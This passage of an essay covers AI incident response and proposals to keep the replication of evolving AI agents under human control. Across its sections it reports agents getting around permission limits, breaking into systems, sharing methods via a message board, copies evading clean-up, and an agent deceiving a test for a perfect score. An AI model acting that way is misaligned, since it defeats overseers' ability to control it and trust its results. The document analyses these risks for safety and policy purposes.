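A broad stop is expensive. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused all model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The company says this was very costly and delayed its research, but gives no figure. Experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took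 unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training, and that teams it had reassigned to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their previous roles.

Stopping only the research model and its derivatives would have been much less disruptive, especially because OpenAI never intended to release that model. But it would have missed the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which account for about a tenth of the transcripts in METR's main search. It might also have missed the agents on another internal model that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

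Suppose that stopping everything costs *A* per day and stopping one lineage costs *B*. If the problem extends beyond that lineage, a narrow stop also allows harm worth *H* per day. Stopping everything is then worthwhile if the probability *p* that the problem extends further satisfies

$$p > \frac{A-B}{H}.$$

With invented figures of $2 million a day for *A*, $200,000 for *B* and $20 million for *H*, the threshold is 9%. People can rarely rule out a 9% chance on the first day of an investigation. As they clear other models, *p* falls and they can restart the work piece by piece. OpenAI restarted this way after 20 July, whereas on 5 July it had repaired one service and resumed everything.

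The harm is hard to estimate in advance, and staff may hesitate to order a very disruptive stop. On 27 June, ending a single test run would have caused little disruption compared with the pauses that followed. Companies therefore need a minimally disruptive stop that on-call staff can use on suspicion, and a broad one for when the suspicion proves justified.

A family tree, which helps people stop a single lineage in an evolving population, would have been a poor guide to which agents to stop in July, because the agents passed methods between models through the message board. Contact with the board would have been a better criterion, covering roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. But METR needed message logs, transcripts and three visits to work out which agents had been in contact with each other, so OpenAI could not have identified them on the day of the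 alarm.

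## Proposals to keep AI reproduction under human control

A company that stops a dangerous AI system also has to keep it from producing successors. Two proposals from 2026 would control that step directly. One, from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, would keep all AI reproduction under central human control. The other, from the head of an AI company, would require a wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one.

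### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios for AI systems that can evolve in Darwin's sense. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criterion and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a criterion. The systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that leave the most copies become common.

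Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution, was a small and safely confined ecosystem in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of those parasites, according to the philosopher Maarten Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* None of this required intelligence. The rabies virus also manipulates its hosts without intelligence, which is one reason Müller and colleagues think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

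Müller and colleagues don't consider breeding safe either. People have bred animals and plants mostly for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, such as fur colour, milk yield or the size of corn cobs. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and an agent that is better at solving hard software problems may also be better at getting around a permission check.

Partial control can make matters worse, as when antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that hides them from a clean-up program. Each sweep removes 99% of the copies without that trait.

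| Sweeps | Copies without the trick | Copies with the trick | Share with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 99% |

Three sweeps remove 99.99% of the copies, but the program can't find the rest, which can keep copying themselves. This is why Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

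### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, had already given reasons for more confidence. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that competition between companies would favour selfish AI. Natural selection in the broad sense occurs whenever individuals differ, some leave more successors than others, and the successors inherit the differences. Dog breeding meets these conditions, as evolution in the wild does, but it has produced many meek, obedient dogs because breeders killed aggressive ones or kept them from having puppies.

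Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI models count as domesticated because companies decide which ones to develop and release, and have good reasons to drop a disobedient model.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as some people breed vicious dogs. They also agree that AI systems that "go feral", or reproduce without human supervision, could pose a grave danger.

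### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed these arguments in a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a short reply. Boudry accepts that blind evolution is dangerous but denies that AI is close to it. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs have not become harder to control. On this view, a drive to dominate would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can run commands and edit files, so greater ability gives the agent more ways to get around a limit.

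The two sides also classify the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right that people chose the criterion, but nobody approved any of the 80 agents before the system made it. *Real-World Robot Evolution* offers a finer classification that separates human assistance with selection from human assistance with reproduction. Picbreeder's users assisted with both for every image. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people assisted with neither once the run had started, though their rules still applied.

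Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. Müller and colleagues point out that users can easily copy and modify these models, and may select for traits such as evading filters. Boudry compares the users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan, and argues that the users' varied aims make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. His argument seems right about AI as a whole but is less reassuring about the worst case, since a single careless user could release an agent that copies itself.

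In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. These systems had not evolved the ability, but Müller and colleagues think it could lead to an ecosystem. They therefore want regulators to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

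Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. Precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry regards deception by current models as mere appearance, partly because deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

In an evolving population, deceiving a test can increase the number of copies made of an agent. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment earned a perfect score by deceiving a test. Such an agent doesn't need to want to survive, because the selection rule favours whatever passes.

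The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after PNAS published the reply, partly supports both sides. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits, so selection for performance did weaken control. After the damage was done, OpenAI withdrew the model, as a breeder would remove a vicious dog.

Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about what would happen if some escaped. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. For populations that people still breed, the two sides disagree about whether selecting for ability makes the agents harder to control, and whether breeders would notice the loss of control in time.

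### Selecting for two traits at once

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for what happens to one trait when they select for another. The breeder's equation is

$$\Delta z = G\beta.$$

Here Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation, and β is how strongly people select on each trait directly. The matrix G contains the inherited variance of each trait and the inherited covariance of each pair of traits, which is negative if individuals that inherit more of one trait tend to inherit less of the other.

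Take an invented population of agents with two traits, performance and controllability, each with a variance of 1. Their covariance is −0.3, so the better performers tend to be slightly harder to control. If people select on performance alone, with a strength of 0.5, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.3\\ -0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ -0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

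Performance rises by 0.5 per generation and controllability falls by 0.15, although nobody selected against it. After ten generations it has fallen by 1.5. To prevent this, people can also select for controllability, with a strength of 0.15:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.3\\ -0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.455\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Controllability now holds steady, and the gain in performance is only 9% smaller. The price depends heavily on the covariance:

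| Covariance | Change in controllability if people ignore it | Selection needed to hold it steady | Performance gain with that selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.455 |
| −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.320 |
| −0.9 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.095 |

Boudry's chess programs would belong in the top row, while Müller and colleagues fear that AI agents belong further down. Neither side gives a figure. If the covariance is modest, domestication slows progress only a little. At −0.9, a company that insisted on controllability would lose about four fifths of its progress, and a competitor that didn't would soon overtake it.

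If people select only for performance, controllability falls faster in a larger population, because choosing the best of more agents is stronger selection. When only the top performer has offspring, controllability falls by about 0.46 per generation in a population of ten and by 0.97 in a population of 1,000. Selecting instead on performance plus 0.3 times controllability would hold controllability steady at either size.

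All this assumes that people can measure controllability directly, but in practice they may have only a test for it. Suppose the test score has a covariance of 0.5 with real controllability and 0.3 with performance, because capable agents are better at passing tests. People select on performance with a strength of 0.5, as before, and on the test score with a strength of 0.15. Developers then see performance rise by 0.545 per generation and the test score by 0.30, but real controllability, which they can't see, falls by 0.075.

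The calculation also assumes that the covariance stays constant. If it moved from −0.3 to −0.6 as the agents found new ways around their limits, controllability would again fall by 0.15 per generation despite the same selection of 0.15. People would therefore have to measure the covariance repeatedly, using tests that the agents have not learned to pass.

### Central control of copying

*Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots should be able to reproduce only in a special centre, where people could limit the number made per day, test each new robot before release and shut down reproduction altogether. Such central control is harder to picture for software, which doesn't need a factory and can be copied on any suitable computer. Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication and treating modified versions of a model as genetic material.

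Regulators would also have to know which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system:

- creates new instances of itself
- passes on prompts, memories, code or other features
- has a way to vary them
- faces selection, for example through benchmarks or market success
- can act on its environment through browsers, cloud services or other tools.

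The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has the first four properties, while its sandbox limits the fifth. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records and give each variant a revocable digital signature. Their proposal would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill, would similarly ask the standards agency NIST for ways to track agents and verify who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

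Software can check signatures on any number of copies, so people could approve a type of agent and let software enforce the decision. This works only on machines that check signatures, and someone who has downloaded a model can run it on one that doesn't. Even a company can overlook copies of its own model, as OpenAI did in July with a running version of a model it had withdrawn. Complete control therefore looks achievable inside a well-run laboratory, but not for models that are already public.

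### A wait between generations

A company can also control reproduction by limiting how soon a new model may help to build its successor. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing is milder than pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not adding a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

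In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal how dangerous AI would behave, but that today's models are worth studying and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and that a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research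 once it has judged the model safe for internal use.

The value of a wait depends on how much people can examine before it ends. With *n* reviewers working 40 hours a week, a wait of *d* days and *h* hours per item, they can examine

$$R=\frac{40\,n\,d}{7\,h}$$

items per generation. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, so 100 reviewers is a realistic number for a large company. At the reading speeds estimated earlier, five minutes for a code change and 50 hours for a very long agent transcript, they could manage:

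| Wait | Hours of review | Code changes | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8,000 | 96,000 | 160 |
| 60 days | 34,300 | 411,000 | 686 |
| 90 days | 51,400 | 617,000 | 1,029 |

Even 100 people with 90 days could not quite read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR had from the July incident. But they could read a good sample and follow up warnings from automatic monitors much more thoroughly than they could in 14 days.

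### When waiting does not help

If each generation produces more output, reviewers can check a smaller share of it during the same waiting period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If each reviewer worked at the same speed, Anthropic would need eight times as many reviewers, or a wait of 720 days instead of 90, to review the same share.

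Extra time also does little to expose rare faults. If reviewers run *N* independent tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After 411,000 tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 137,000, so a model that handles 100 million tasks a day could fail up to about 730 times a day. Extending the wait from 60 to 90 days would lower that limit only to about 490, and the extra tests would be even less informative if the model behaved differently when tested.

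The wait applies when one major model helps to build the next, so it does not affect a population that evolves around a fixed model. In 90 days, a company could complete six consecutive two-week runs like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A wait also would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not building a successor.

The rule's effect depends on how it defines a "much stronger" model. If it applied only to models at least 10% better than their predecessors on some agreed measure, a company could roughly double its models' performance in nine steps of 8% without ever having to wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

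Waiting doesn't change the numbers in the breeder's equation either. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, so if controllability falls by 0.15 per generation, the wait limits the fall to 0.6 a year, but controllability still falls. To reverse the fall, reviewers need the power to reject a model or have it retrained. Amodei's other principles would give authorities the power to block training or release. The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk".

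Reviewers also need access. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have almost the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have so far given them less, partly to protect intellectual property. Mowshowitz also doubts that required tests and risk reports will be effective, because a company that wanted to game them could.

Developers who don't wait could catch up with those who do. Amodei says US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Chinese companies kept their pace and each wait delayed American progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models. Still, Anthropic itself says that a meaningful slowdown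 would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Who would set the wait

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar charge, according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that rules for companies with many lawyers would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out. He also argues that Amodei proposes no check on the officials who could stop a model.

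Trump objected to the September calls for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits, embedded evaluators and risk reports have fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a small company that is catching up. The wait applies only to models that greatly advance the frontier, so it would mostly slow the leaders. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to request. But the leaders could still benefit if they helped define what counts as a "much stronger" model, or if the wait also applied to a rival about to overtake them.

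Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar says people must ban AI too powerful for them to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes even a pause, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

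Without a law requiring it, Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the decision. A legally required delay would let an agency judge the company's progress, which Anthropic now judges itself, but an agency without enough qualified reviewers of its own would have to rely on the company's account.
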